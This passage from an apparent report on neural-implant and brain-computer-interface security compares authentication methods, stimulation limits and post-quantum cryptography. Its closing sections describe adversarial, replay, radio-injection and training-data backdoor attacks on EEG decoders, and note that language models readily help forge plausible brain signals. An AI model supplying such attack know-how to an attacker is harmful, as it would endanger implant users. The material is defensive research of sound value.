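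The critics doubt that an attacker would have to guess at random, because a camera can detect a pulse from small changes in skin color. In a 2013 test, Rostami and colleagues filmed four people from 50 centimeters away and did little better than guessing. But Rushanan, Foo Kune and colleagues (2014), in *An Evaluation of ECG use in Cryptography for Implantable Medical Devices*, argued that this protection might not hold and described early experiments that also tracked small head movements. Video analysis has improved a great deal since then, so the 2013 test is now weak evidence that the protection works.

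The heartbeats may also be less random than they look. In *Heartbeats Do Not Make Good Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, Ortiz-Martin, Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) tested 19 sets of recordings from 1,353 people. Only one set did well on both groups of randomness tests, and it was among the three that Rostami and colleagues had used. In *Extracting Randomness From The Trend of IPI for Cryptographic Operators*, Chizari and Lupu (2018) developed a better way to extract bits from heartbeats. They still judged the bits too weak to serve as a secret key, but good enough to protect a key while two devices exchange it.

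Some of the Leuven researchers later found serious weaknesses in the design and implementation of the heartbeat protocol (Marin, Argones Rúa and colleagues, 2019, *On the difficulty of using patient's physiological signals in cryptographic protocols*). They recommend fuzzy extractors, a mathematical method for turning two slightly different readings into the same key.

Heartbeat access has two further drawbacks for a brain implant. Most neurostimulators don't measure the heart, and Siddiqi and colleagues expect adding this ability to require significant changes. The protocol also opens the implant to any programmer if the heart signal goes flat, on the reasoning that delay endangers a dying patient more than an attacker does.

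### Whether touch is enough

Rostami and colleagues argue that basing access to an implant on touch is common sense, since anyone who can touch a patient can already harm or help them. Siddiqi and colleagues add that a patient would fend off a stranger who pressed a device against their skin.

This argument applies better to people with pacemakers than to people with BCIs, many of whom can't move or speak. The woman with the example device could push somebody away with one arm, but she speaks through her phone, so she couldn't call for help if the attacker had taken it. A violent partner could wait until she was asleep. A changed setting also leaves less evidence than a blow, so an attacker may prefer it to easier ways of hurting her.

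A touch requirement also doesn't distinguish a nurse from a surgeon. *POKs Based Secure and Energy-Efficient Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) makes this objection and proposes that the patient carry a card that does the heavy computing for the implant. Siddiqi and colleagues reply that the patient would then need the card at all times, including in an emergency.

Their own design uses touch only when the hospital server can't be reached, and gives the person touching the patient a paramedic's permissions, which don't include installing firmware. This is a sensible compromise, except that they would let makers of implants they consider less critical, including neurostimulators, drop the smart card and the stored signature in emergencies. Nobody could then tell who had changed the settings, and tampering with a neurostimulator is already hard to distinguish from illness.

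### Shields, phones and distance checks

An implant that can't accept new software needs protection from outside the body. Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues (2011), in *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats*, designed a shield, a radio that the patient wears. It jams unauthorized commands, and it jams the implant's transmissions so that nobody nearby can read them. The shield subtracts its own jamming signal from what it receives, so it can still read the implant's transmissions. An authorized programmer communicates with the shield over an encrypted link.

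According to R&D World, earlier radios of this kind would have needed antennas about half a meter apart, while the shield uses two antennas close together. The prototype ran on laboratory radio boards. In an emergency, a rescuer can remove the shield or switch it off. An attacker can do the same, and the implant is also exposed whenever the patient leaves the shield at home or the shield's battery runs out. R&D World doubted that patients would carry one unless they took the threat seriously.

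A phone can do a similar job without an extra device. In *e-SAFE* (2018), the patient's phone approves each programmer, and an emergency doctor can unlock the phone with the unconscious patient's finger. The design doesn't cover a patient who is unconscious and has lost the phone. It would also be a poor fit for the example implant, because attackers can reach the patient's phone over the internet more easily than they can get near her.

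Other schemes, which Siddiqi and colleagues review only briefly, require the programmer to prove that it is close to the implant. One way is to time its reply. Radio waves travel 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a distant device can't answer as quickly as a near one, however strong its transmitter. The timing has to be exact, since an error of ten billionths of a second in the round trip shifts the measured distance by 1.5 meters. Sound is much slower, so it is easier to time. A distance check keeps out a remote attacker, but it accepts anyone in the room, and it would accept a hacked phone in the patient's pocket if the phone had the right transmitter.

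### Rice University's battery-free implants

Engineers at Rice University have built authentication into an implant the size of a grain of rice. It has no battery and draws power from a hub the patient wears. If the hub moves sideways, the implant receives less power. Healthcare in Europe's *Protecting wireless medical implants from being hacked* describes how Kaiyuan Yang's team uses this apparent defect to let the patient enter a code. A short movement of the hub stands for 1 and a longer one for 0, so the patient can confirm a login by moving the hub in a set pattern.

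Someone who stole the password over the internet couldn't make this movement. In an emergency, the implant sends a temporary signal that only a nearby device can detect, and the rescuer enters the matching pattern. This works without an internet connection or a secret shared in advance.

In a test with volunteers, the implant recognized 98.72% of patterns, so it would misread about one in 78. This measures ease of use, not resistance to attack. A pattern of six movements allows only 64 combinations, so the implant would have to limit the number of tries. Because the method depends on wireless power, it can't protect ordinary battery-powered neurostimulators.

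| Method | Who gets in | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each implant (Siddiqi and colleagues) | Staff with a card and PIN, approved by the hospital server | Server, smart cards, some battery energy | Theft of the server's keys; needs a connection |
| Key sent through the skin (Marin and colleagues) | Anyone who touches the patient for about 1.5 seconds | Small hardware changes | Partners, carers, hacked wearables |
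| Matching heartbeats (Rostami and colleagues) | Anyone who touches the patient for 11 to 15 seconds | Heart sensor in the implant | Doubtful randomness, filming from a distance, protocol flaws |
| Shield (Gollakota and colleagues) | Anyone the shield approves, or everyone if it is off | A device to wear and charge | No protection without it |
| Distance check | Anyone close enough | Very exact timing | Doesn't identify the person |
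| Movement pattern (Rice University) | Anyone nearby with a hub and the pattern | Works only with wireless power | Short codes |

For the example device, the best choice is a separate key for routine care, with touch as the fallback in emergencies. The separate key keeps out people who live with the patient but have no card, and touch gives access to a doctor who can't reach the server. The implant should record every use of the emergency route, even if it can store only the time.

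### What a secure session costs the battery

Makers have long argued that strong security is too demanding for an implant. Siddiqi and colleagues measured how much energy it uses. A short session with one command took 16.6 microjoules (millionths of a joule) without security and 108.3 with it, on a chip with built-in encryption hardware. The same protocol took 217.9 microjoules in software alone.

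The sixfold increase has a small effect on the implant's total energy use. The researchers modeled a pacemaker that uses 16.60 joules a day without security, including a two-minute transmission to a bedside monitor. Adding security raises the total to 17.69 joules, which would shorten a ten-year battery life by about seven months, to 10 × 16.60 / 17.69 = 9.4 years.

Almost all of this loss comes from protecting the two-minute transmission rather than from authenticating whoever is connecting. A short secure session uses an extra 91.7 microjoules. One session a day for ten years adds up to 0.33 joules, which is what the pacemaker uses in about half an hour. A manufacturer that wants to save energy should therefore send less data and keep the authentication.

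These figures come from a pacemaker because its battery can't be recharged. Neurostimulators generally use more power, so security would take a smaller share of the total, and many are rechargeable.

Failed logins are a greater danger to the battery because an attacker can repeat them. Each check of a caller uses 59.6 microjoules of the implant's energy. Fifty false requests a second would use about 257 joules a day, more than the implant normally uses in two weeks. Marin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such an attack cut battery life from several years to a few weeks. Siddiqi and colleagues propose powering the check with energy harvested from the caller's radio signal and switching to the battery only after the check succeeds. A second processor would keep the therapy running in the meantime.

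### What a faster attacker gains

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker who tries keys S times faster reduces a key's effective length by log₂ S bits, or about 20 bits for a million-fold speed-up. A random 128-bit key is easily long enough to remain secure after that reduction.

A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, which gives it about 20 bits of strength. It can protect an implant only if something limits the number of guesses, as a smart card does when it locks after several wrong tries. If an attacker could record a session and test PINs against the recording, that limit wouldn't apply and the PIN would be useless.

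Making a secret longer doesn't help if every unit shares it, as the credential in the FL-100 headset showed. Suppose that extracting a key from one implant cost $10,000 in equipment and labor. If the maker gave each of its 2,000 implants a different key, opening them all would cost $20 million. With a shared key, it would cost $10,000, or $5 each. AI tools may lower the cost of an extraction, but if the keys are different, the attacker still has to extract one from every implant.

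### When the algorithm itself weakens

The arithmetic for a 128-bit key applies only if an attacker can do no better than guess. The security of RSA, a widely used public-key method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, and mathematicians know methods for this that are far better than guessing. RSA keys are therefore much longer, and they become weaker as these methods and computers improve.

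According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020 and was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 with the company's AI agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with fleets of data-center graphics processors.

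The standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number N with the best established method is

exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

By this estimate, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit number, and a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much. A million-fold speed-up would therefore be far more than enough to go from 896 bits to 1024, but far too little to reach 2048. The estimate assumes today's method, though, and someone could find a faster method during an implant's life.

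Suppose a maker had built a 1024-bit RSA key into every implant in 2015 to check that firmware updates were genuine. Anyone who factored that key now could sign an update that all those implants would accept. The result would be the same as if a shared password had leaked, even though the maker had leaked nothing. The heartbeat protocol also uses RSA to set up its encrypted channel, so a maker that adopted it with short keys would have to replace them.

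A large quantum computer would do more damage, because it could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the more compact public-key method that Bluetooth uses for pairing. Ordinary secret keys would be less affected. The best known quantum search takes roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which reduces a 128-bit key to the strength of 64 bits and a 256-bit key to 128. *On the Energy Cost of Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (Liu, Ramachandran and Jurdak, 2026) therefore treats 256-bit keys as safe enough and concentrates on how two devices agree on them.

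No quantum computer can break this encryption yet, but an attacker can record encrypted brain data today and decrypt it once one can. Bagley and colleagues say that banks and intelligence agencies take this threat seriously, while makers of biomedical devices have paid it little attention. False commands are less urgent because an attacker can't send them until such a computer exists. But an implant placed in 2026 may still be in use in 2040, so its design should address both problems.

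### Post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematical problems that researchers believe quantum computers can't solve quickly. In ML-KEM, the main US standard for agreeing on keys, the implant creates a public key and a private key and sends the public one to the programmer. The programmer uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends back the result. The implant decrypts the secret with its private key, and both devices derive the session key from it.

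An ML-KEM public key takes 800 to 1,568 bytes, compared with 65 for an elliptic-curve key, and the ML-KEM reply is about as long as its key. On a Bluetooth development board, Liu and colleagues measured about 328 microjoules for ordinary elliptic-curve pairing and 721 to 2,633 for ML-KEM. The radio often used more of this energy than the computation did. At the lowest security level, larger data packets cut the radio's energy use from about 790 microjoules to about 320.

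An implant's battery can supply enough energy for even the most energy-intensive version. One exchange a day for ten years would use 9.6 joules, about as much as the pacemaker in the earlier example uses in 14 hours. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from different hardware.

Tests on larger computers leave out most of this energy use. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) found that the energy needed to create ML-KEM keys on seven Raspberry Pi boards was mostly within 2 to 12% of that needed for elliptic-curve methods. This is encouraging for a clinician's tablet or a home monitor, but these boards are far more powerful than an implant, and creating a key doesn't use the radio.

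Very small implants may need special hardware. The Quantum Insider's *New Chip Can Protect Wireless Biomedical Devices From Quantum Attacks* (2026) describes an MIT chip that runs several post-quantum methods with 20 to 60 times the energy efficiency of earlier designs. The chip also generates its own random numbers and resists attempts to read keys from its power use.

Like the older exchanges, ML-KEM doesn't prove who is at the other end. The devices still need a shared secret or a digital signature, and post-quantum signatures are also long. ML-DSA, the main standard, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. A design like that of Siddiqi and colleagues avoids much of this in the implant, because it uses only its own secret key there. The maker could lengthen that key to 256 bits and put the post-quantum methods in the tablet, the card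 and the server, which are easier to replace.

### Making algorithms replaceable

An implant can switch algorithms later only if its messages name the algorithm in use and its memory has room for a larger program and longer keys. Siddiqi and colleagues needed about 8 kilobytes of extra program memory for their whole protocol, so the extra space is feasible if the maker reserves it before surgery.

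An update that installs a new algorithm must be signed with a method that is still secure. If the implant's only signature method has been broken, an attacker can install software as easily as the maker can. The maker can guard against this by requiring each update to have two signatures based on different mathematical problems.

Implants also have to stop accepting old algorithms. Siddiqi and colleagues trace several weaknesses in bank cards to less secure options that the industry kept for compatibility with old equipment. An attacker could alter the unencrypted opening messages to force a payment terminal to use a weaker option. An implant that accepted both an old and a new algorithm would be vulnerable to the same attack. The maker therefore has to disable the old algorithm permanently, but only after every clinic that treats patients with the implant has a programmer that can use the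 new one.

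## Limiting what any accepted command can do

An implant that authenticates every command can still accept a harmful one. Someone may have stolen a doctor's card and PIN or copied the keys from a hospital's server, or the authentication software may contain a mistake. FDA notes in its 2026 guidance that cryptographic checks can show that nobody altered a command, but not that its contents are valid. It therefore recommends that devices also check, where appropriate, whether incoming values fall within safe limits.

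A stimulation limit is a ceiling on current, charge or timing that the device enforces regardless of the command. Charge matters because too much of it passing through a small electrode can damage tissue. Engineers calculate the charge density of a pulse as

current × pulse width / electrode area.

*Benchtop and bedside validation of a low-cost programmable cortical stimulator* describes a research device that locks if a user requests more than 30 microcoulombs per square centimeter. This limit comes from animal studies, and the first deep brain stimulator approved in the United States had the same one.

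To limit charge density, the device has to cap pulse width as well as current. Suppose current is capped at 6 milliamps and the electrode has an area of 0.06 square centimeters. At full current, a pulse of 0.1 milliseconds gives a charge density of 10 microcoulombs per square centimeter, and a pulse of 0.4 milliseconds gives 40. For implants with many electrodes, *Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also sets limits on the total current and on how many electrodes can be active at once.

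### Where the limit sits

| Place | What an attacker needs to get past it | Cost to treatment | Correcting it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or programmer | Another way to send commands | Small, since the maker can set different ranges for different uses | App update |
| Implant firmware | A command that bypasses the limit, or altered firmware | Small to medium | Firmware update, after testing |
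| Separate circuit that the main software can't rewrite | Physical changes to the implant, or a harm the circuit doesn't measure | Largest, since one ceiling has to suit every patient | Usually surgery |

CISA reported that the programmer's established range still applied despite the 2023 Medtronic flaw. But the FL-100's shared credential could be used to override the headset's safety limits, according to the CISA advisory that Blue Goat Cyber reproduces. Pulsetto's hidden commands could disable its safety mechanisms, according to the CISA summary in Blue Goat Cyber's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator*.

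CISA did not publish where the two home stimulators enforced their limits, but a Bluetooth command could override them, so software must have controlled at least some of them. Someone who sent commands to the Medtronic implant without the app might have been able to exceed the Medtronic limit, unless the implant enforced the same range itself.

*Auricular vagus nerve stimulator for closed-loop biofeedback-based operation* (Dabiri, Zeiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype ear stimulator that shows how a separate circuit can work. The device limits the current to 1 milliamp and monitors the current and voltage reaching the patient. If either goes out of bounds, it cuts the power for stimulation without involving its microcontroller, the small computer that runs the software. The team designed this to protect against faults, not attackers, so a maker who copied the idea would also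 have to ensure that software couldn't change the bounds.

An even simpler physical safeguard is a capacitor in series with the electrode, as in the laboratory stimulator described in *Modular Current Stimulation System for Pre-clinical Studies*. The capacitor blocks steady current in one direction, which can change tissue acidity and cause injury, and no software can turn this protection off. But it lets pulses through, including excessive ones. For those, the stimulator relies on an on-screen warning, which would not stop an attacker.

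### A worked example

Suppose a patient normally receives 2 units of stimulation and starts having side effects at 3. The implant's hardware ceiling is 4, just below the level that could damage tissue. If an attacker forges a command for 10 units, the patient receives 4. The ceiling prevents an injury, but the patient still gets twice the usual dose and has side effects.

A limit's effect also depends on how the implant handles requests that exceed it. Downing and colleagues note that existing safeguards clip such requests, scale them down or drop them. If a patient's stimulator is set to 2, the limit is 4 and a command requests 10, clipping raises the setting to 4, while dropping the command leaves it at 2. Dropping is safer for a stimulator whose settings rarely change, because a request for 10 is almost certainly a mistake or an attack. It would suit a visual implant less well, since the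 wearer would miss part of the picture whenever a request exceeded the limit.

Requests for unsafe stimulation can occur without an attacker. Downing and colleagues tested machine-learning models that turn camera images into stimulation for the retina or the visual part of the brain. They automatically altered the images and found many that made the models exceed safety limits. They also warn that a safeguard that silently corrects these requests hides the problem in the model. An implant should therefore record each correction, which could also give an investigator evidence of an attack.

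An attacker who knew the limit could ask for 3.5. Limits on strength also don't restrict which electrodes deliver the current, and the right amount of current through the wrong electrodes may be useless or unpleasant. The safe range can also change. Bagley and colleagues point out that a doctor might prescribe a medicine that makes seizures more likely without realizing that the stimulator needs adjusting.

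A ceiling on stimulation wouldn't block a command that sets it to 0. A maker could add a minimum, but doctors sometimes need to stop stimulation quickly. A better option is to accept a command to switch off for a short time and require stronger proof that the command is legitimate for a longer one. For risky operations, the FDA recommends a physical action, such as pressing a switch, in addition to authentication. It also suggests giving a programming device extra privileges when the device sends a very short-range signal that an ordinary radio can't produce.

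### Slowing a change and recovering from it

A limit on the rate of change gives the patient time to notice. If the implant's setting could rise by only half a unit every ten minutes, a forged change from 2 to 4 would take 40 minutes, and the patient would reach 3, the level that causes side effects, after 20 minutes. The limit has to apply to the total change over time, or an attacker could get around it by sending many small commands.

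Rate limits can conflict with treatment. Some spinal cord stimulators adjust each pulse based on the body's response to the previous one, because the distance between the electrodes and the spinal cord changes when a person moves. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) explains that a cough can briefly make the stimulation too strong, but that a fast enough correction prevents discomfort. A strict rate limit would block that correction. The implant could instead allow fast changes within a narrow range and only slow changes outside it.

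An implant with a safe default program can return to it when its current settings are suspect. FDA recommends that an authorized person be able to restore a trusted configuration. Some devices also have an automatic fallback, and the right one depends on the illness. Marks and colleagues report that adaptive deep brain stimulators may revert to constant stimulation if the recorded signal becomes unusable. NeuroPace's RNS, which detects the start of a seizure and stimulates to interrupt it, instead stops treatment after certain serious faults until a clinician reprograms it.

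Stopping stimulation when a fault occurs protects the patient from a faulty stimulator, but it also lets anyone who can cause a fault switch off the treatment. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, the implant should default to a modest dose, stored where ordinary commands can't change it.

Patients can also have their own off switch. A person with the RNS can suspend treatment by holding a magnet within an inch of the implant, and treatment resumes when they take the magnet away. This needs no phone, password or network. A stranger with a magnet could also suspend treatment, but only while holding it there. Clinicians can disable the feature. It is little help to someone who can't move their arms, but the woman with the example device could use it with her working arm.

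If an attacker altered the firmware, a magnet that directly disconnects the stimulation circuit would still work, but the firmware could ignore a magnet that only sends it a request.

### Protecting the battery and working offline

An accepted command can drain an implant's battery even if it never changes the stimulation. Marks and colleagues advise against continuous data streaming from implants with non-rechargeable batteries because it brings forward replacement surgery. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* reports that the batteries in most implanted deep brain stimulators last only two to five years.

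A daily energy allowance for the radio would limit how quickly an attacker could drain the battery. Suppose a battery holds 1,460 units of energy and treatment uses one unit a day, so the battery lasts four years. Continuous streaming that used another nine units a day would empty it in 146 days. If the implant allowed streaming only 0.1 units a day, the battery would last 1,327 days even under constant attack, a loss of a little over four months. The allowance would also interrupt some legitimate recordings, so a clinician would need a way to extend it in person. Stronger stimulation also uses more energy, which is another reason to limit it.

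If an implant needs a network connection to deliver treatment, an attacker can easily stop the treatment by blocking the connection. FDA recommends that makers specify how well each component works when it loses contact with the others, including for long periods. The RNS detects and responds to seizures within the implant, while slower analysis runs on outside computers. Responding within the implant is also medically better because it avoids network delays. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* notes that a delay of even 200 milliseconds may matter when a device is trying to stop a seizure.

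Schroder and colleagues argue that BCIs need a connection only to transfer data or change settings, and propose letting patients turn it on and off from a phone. This would give attackers less time to reach the implant. But an attacker who already controlled the phone could turn the connection back on, so a magnet or a button on a separate device would be a stronger control. Keeping the connection off would also delay warnings and security updates.

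### Keeping attackers away from the code that enforces limits

Much of an implant's software does work unrelated to safety limits, such as handling radio messages, storing recordings and preparing reports. If it all runs together with the code that enforces the limits, a mistake in any part may let an attacker alter them. FDA recommends isolating processes from one another to contain a break-in.

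But isolation on a single chip can fail. Bagley and colleagues cite Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's memory, and Rowhammer, which let software alter memory it had no permission to touch. They recommend treating the choice of hardware as a security decision and physically separating sensitive computation. In the example implant, a small second processor that never handles radio messages could check every stimulation setting, though it would take up space and use some energy.

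The implant also has to reject altered software. It can do this by installing an update only if the maker's digital signature is valid (signed firmware) and by checking the signature again each time it starts (secure boot). Bagley and colleagues report that commercial wearable BCIs often lack these protections.

A valid signature doesn't make old software safe. Schroder and colleagues want implants to return to a stable version if an update fails, while the FDA discourages returning to older versions because attackers can exploit flaws that the update fixed. A maker can satisfy both by having the implant keep the old version until the new one has started correctly, then blocking any return to it. If the maker later has to reverse an update, the FDA suggests signing a specific authorization for that change.

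Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In C, which is common in embedded software, programmers must prevent these errors themselves. Most of the evidence for switching comes from outside neurotechnology, including the memory errors Forescout found in networking software. Rewriting tested code can introduce new mistakes, so it is best to start with the code that reads incoming messages. A memory-safe language would not have removed Pulsetto's hidden commands, because the software was written to accept them.

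Formal verification mathematically proves that software meets a precise requirement, such as "no sequence of commands can produce a current above 4." Testing can find violations, as Downing and colleagues did, but usually can't show that none remain. Bagley and colleagues call formal verification essential whenever possible, and cite its use on the Space Shuttle's software and the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol. These examples show that it is practical for important software, but they don't show how much it would cost an implant maker.

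Separating the code makes a proof much easier. If the limit checker looked only at three settings with 256 possible values each, a computer could test all 16.8 million combinations. Once the checker must also store past commands to enforce a rate limit, the number of cases becomes far larger and a proof becomes more useful. But the proof covers only the stated requirement, so it wouldn't show that 4 was the wrong ceiling or protect against equipment that makes a chip skip an instruction.

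### Stimulators that respond to recorded signals

A self-adjusting stimulator can give the wrong dose without a forged command or a software fault. Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, for example, increases the dose when the recorded signal shows a stronger brain rhythm associated with slow movement, even if that signal is false.

False signals already occur by accident, and attackers could also forge them. Marks and colleagues put the brain signal at about a millionth of a volt, so the heartbeat or the stimulator's own pulses can obscure it. They also list theft detectors and induction cooktops as possible sources of interference for spinal cord stimulators.

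Marks and colleagues recommend limits on how far the software can adjust the stimulation, checks for implausible signals, and a fixed fallback setting. The fallback could be the last setting known to be good, but the designer has to define "good" carefully, because a false signal may have been increasing the stimulation for some time before the implant detected it.

The RNS also limits how often it responds. It delivers at most five treatments for each detected event, then waits for the detection to end before starting again. A clinician sets a maximum number of stimulation episodes per day. These limits apply no matter how convincing a false signal is, but enough false detections could use up the daily maximum before a real seizure.

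*Why Meditation Wearables Fail* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for headsets that combine EEG with stimulation. The user would set the current with a physical control at the start of a session, and software could not change it in response to the EEG. Users of meditation headsets would lose little under this rule, but people with Parkinson's disease would lose more. Marks and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that make self-adjusting stimulators, describe a trial in which one adaptive method gave patients 1.3 more hours of good symptom control a day than constant stimulation. Letting software adjust stimulation only within a narrow range keeps much of that benefit and limits what a false signal can do.

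### When a limit prevents useful treatment

Doctors have good reason to object to fixed limits, because patients respond differently to the same dose and their needs can change as the illness progresses or tissue grows around the electrodes. The right limit also depends on the hardware. *Modular Current Stimulation System for Pre-clinical Studies* gives a safe charge density of about 30 microcoulombs per square centimeter for the large electrodes used in clinics, but 100 to 200 for microelectrodes. A circuit designed for the large electrodes could restrict microelectrodes to less than a third of their safe range.

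The best answer is to use two limits, one in hardware and one in firmware. The hardware limit should prevent tissue damage, and the maker should base it on the particular electrode, not on the dose most patients need. The firmware limit should be lower and set for each patient. Marks and colleagues recommend finding the dose at which symptoms improve and the dose at which side effects begin, then keeping stimulation between them.

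For the patient in the worked example, the personal limit might be 2.8. The implant would reject the forged commands for 10 and 3.5. If the patient later needed 3.2, a doctor could raise the limit during a visit, using a very short-range signal as extra proof. Remote programming would still work within the existing limit, so most patients would need no additional visits.

A higher dose isn't always more effective. Marks and colleagues note that slightly too much stimulation of the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, can trigger abnormal activity instead of suppressing it. Even so, a few patients may benefit from a dose above the hardware ceiling, and later research may show that the ceiling was too low. Patients who would benefit from a higher dose would have to go without it or have surgery to replace the implant.

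## Protecting the decoder and the recorded brain data

An implant can reject a command to deliver 10 units of stimulation because that is outside the safe range, but a decoder's output has no safe range. The woman with the example device might have wanted to say any sentence the decoder produces, so her phone can't detect a false one by its content.

The decoder can produce a false sentence even if the implant, the phone and the encryption between them work correctly. It learns during training which patterns of brain activity go with which words, then picks the closest match for whatever signal arrives. Most decoders can't report that a signal resembles nothing in their training data or didn't come from a brain.

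### How an attacker can fool a decoder

One way to attack a decoder is to add a disturbance to the signal that is too small for anyone to notice. This works because the decoder combines thousands of measurements. For example, many studies use a public set of EEG recordings in which nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. Four seconds of signal from 22 channels, sampled 250 times a second, contains 22,000 measurements.

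The simplest kind of decoder scores each movement by multiplying each of its 22,000 input numbers by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the weights are all the same size, and an attacker changes every number by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the score for the wrong movement. The combined effect is 22,000 times that of a single change. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their combined effect is typically only √22,000, or about 148, times that of a single change. The attacker's changes therefore move the score about 148 times as far as random noise of the same strength. Real decoders are more complicated, but they often respond to very small changes in roughly this way.

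To choose the right directions, the attacker needs the decoder itself or a similar one to practice on. An attacker without either could still replay a genuine recording so that the decoder repeats an old command, or construct an artificial signal with the features the decoder responds to.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the trained decoder give an output the attacker chose when a hidden trigger appears. The decoder otherwise works normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

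### Experiments from 2020 to 2024

*Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed that a tiny disturbance could make an EEG speller type whatever an attacker wanted. Spellers let people who can't move choose letters by looking at them. The main speller in the study shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns in turn. The brain produces a characteristic response 250 to 500 milliseconds after the row or column containing the wanted character flashes, and the speller types the character where that row and column cross.

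The researchers used public recordings of two people, with 100 test characters each. The table gives the results for 15 flashes of each row and column per character.

| Output of the speller | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| User's letter, clean signal | 91% | 93% |
| User's letter, random noise added | 92% | 91% |
| User's letter, under attack | 4% | 5% |
| Attacker's letter, under attack | 95% | 91% |

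The random noise was as strong as the attacker's disturbance, which, while present, had less than 1% of the brain signal's power. The team got similar results with recordings from eight people with ALS. They also misled a second type of speller, in which every character flickers at its own rate.

Earlier attacks on signals that unfold over time needed the whole signal to calculate the disturbance, and by then the command had already gone through. Zhang and colleagues prepared a fixed disturbance in advance, so an attacker could add it as the signal arrived. But they simulated the attack on stored recordings. Some of the same researchers later conceded that such attacks are very difficult in practice, because the attacker has to insert the disturbance between the signal processing and the decoder.

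Their next attack removed much of that difficulty. In *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) planted a trigger that resembled ordinary electrical interference. The attacker did not need to know when a test signal began, and the tampered training examples came from a person whose other recordings were not in the training data. The experiments used several types of decoder and three public datasets, of 16, nine and eight people.

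In one dataset, tampered examples equal to 1% of the training data were enough for the trigger to work about 80% of the time. In the other two, 4% made it work about 60% of the time. Accuracy on normal signals hardly changed. The team suggested that an attacker could help collect the data, or could publish a tampered dataset and wait for developers to use it. They added the trigger to the recordings by computer and left real electrical interference to future work.

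*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) then moved the attack to the signal-processing software. A barely visible change to how this software combined the channels left decoders no more accurate than guessing. When the researchers used such a change as a backdoor trigger, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests.

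In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) transmitted radio signals that EEG hardware picked up and recorded as brain waves. The attack worked on a research device from Neuroelectrics, an open-source device from OpenBCI and a consumer headset from Muse. The researchers also made a virtual keyboard type any character they chose, crashed a drone, and made a meditation program report false mental states.

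The MIT attack requires no access to the data or the software, though the attacker has to be within radio range. The false signal enters before the device turns voltages into numbers, so the device would encrypt and authenticate it like a real one.

### The NERVE attacks

*NERVE Attacks* (Tarkhani, Madhavapeddy and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest study so far of attacks on EEG-based BCIs. It sorts the attacks into five kinds, whose initials spell NERVE. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2022 headset study that found more than 300 flaws.

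| Kind of attack | What it does | Most relevant defense |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-mimetic forgery | Makes the decoder accept an artificial signal built without any data from the user | Authenticated link |
| Evasion via desynchronization | Shifts the signal by a fraction of a second, so the decoder misses the informative part | None published |
| Replay-based hijacking | Repeats a real recording to issue an old command again | Authenticated link that rejects old messages |
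| Vein tapping | Exploits conventional weaknesses, such as unencrypted radio links and readable model files | Encryption, authentication, control of data flows |
| Embedded backdoors | Makes the decoder respond to a trigger disguised as a blink, a muscle twitch or electrical interference | Control of training data, retraining on the user's own signals |

Researchers built EEGle, an AI-assisted program for analyzing the security of BCIs, and used it to find 17 new attacks specific to brain signals. They also found that backdoors differ in how well they balance stealth and reliability. They are offering EEGle to others who build or check these devices.

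In their main demonstration, the researchers attacked the BCI game from CYBATHLON 2024, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. Players move a cursor, steer a wheelchair and use a robotic arm to operate an ice machine. According to Madhavapeddy, the team hijacked all three tasks in about 8 seconds, using replayed recordings, altered recordings and artificial signals. In the ice machine task, a wrong output tipped the robotic arm over.

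The wheelchair and the arm exist only in the game, so the demonstration endangered nobody. A real wheelchair would have brakes, speed limits and perhaps obstacle sensors, which might prevent a false command from causing an injury. The 8 seconds covers only the hijacking, not the time the researchers spent finding the weaknesses and preparing.

The study also found that generative AI makes these attacks possible for people without expertise. A forged signal has to look physiologically plausible, and language models readily supply the values that make it so. *A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface* (Mezzina, Annese and De Venuto, 2021) had already described fake brain signals made from other people's recordings, which standard decoders failed to recognize as fake. Because this now takes less knowledge, makers shouldn't rely on the difficulty of neuroscience to protect a decoder.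 They can do more to keep attackers from getting a forged signal into the system, which the attack still requires.

All of these experiments used EEG, and their success rates don't apply to implants. An implant's electrodes lie inside the body, which weakens radio interference, and few outsiders have implant recordings to practice on. But implants also use trained decoders, and a replayed recording would contain the same brain signals as the original. Implant makers should therefore test for the same failures.

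### Checking where a signal came from

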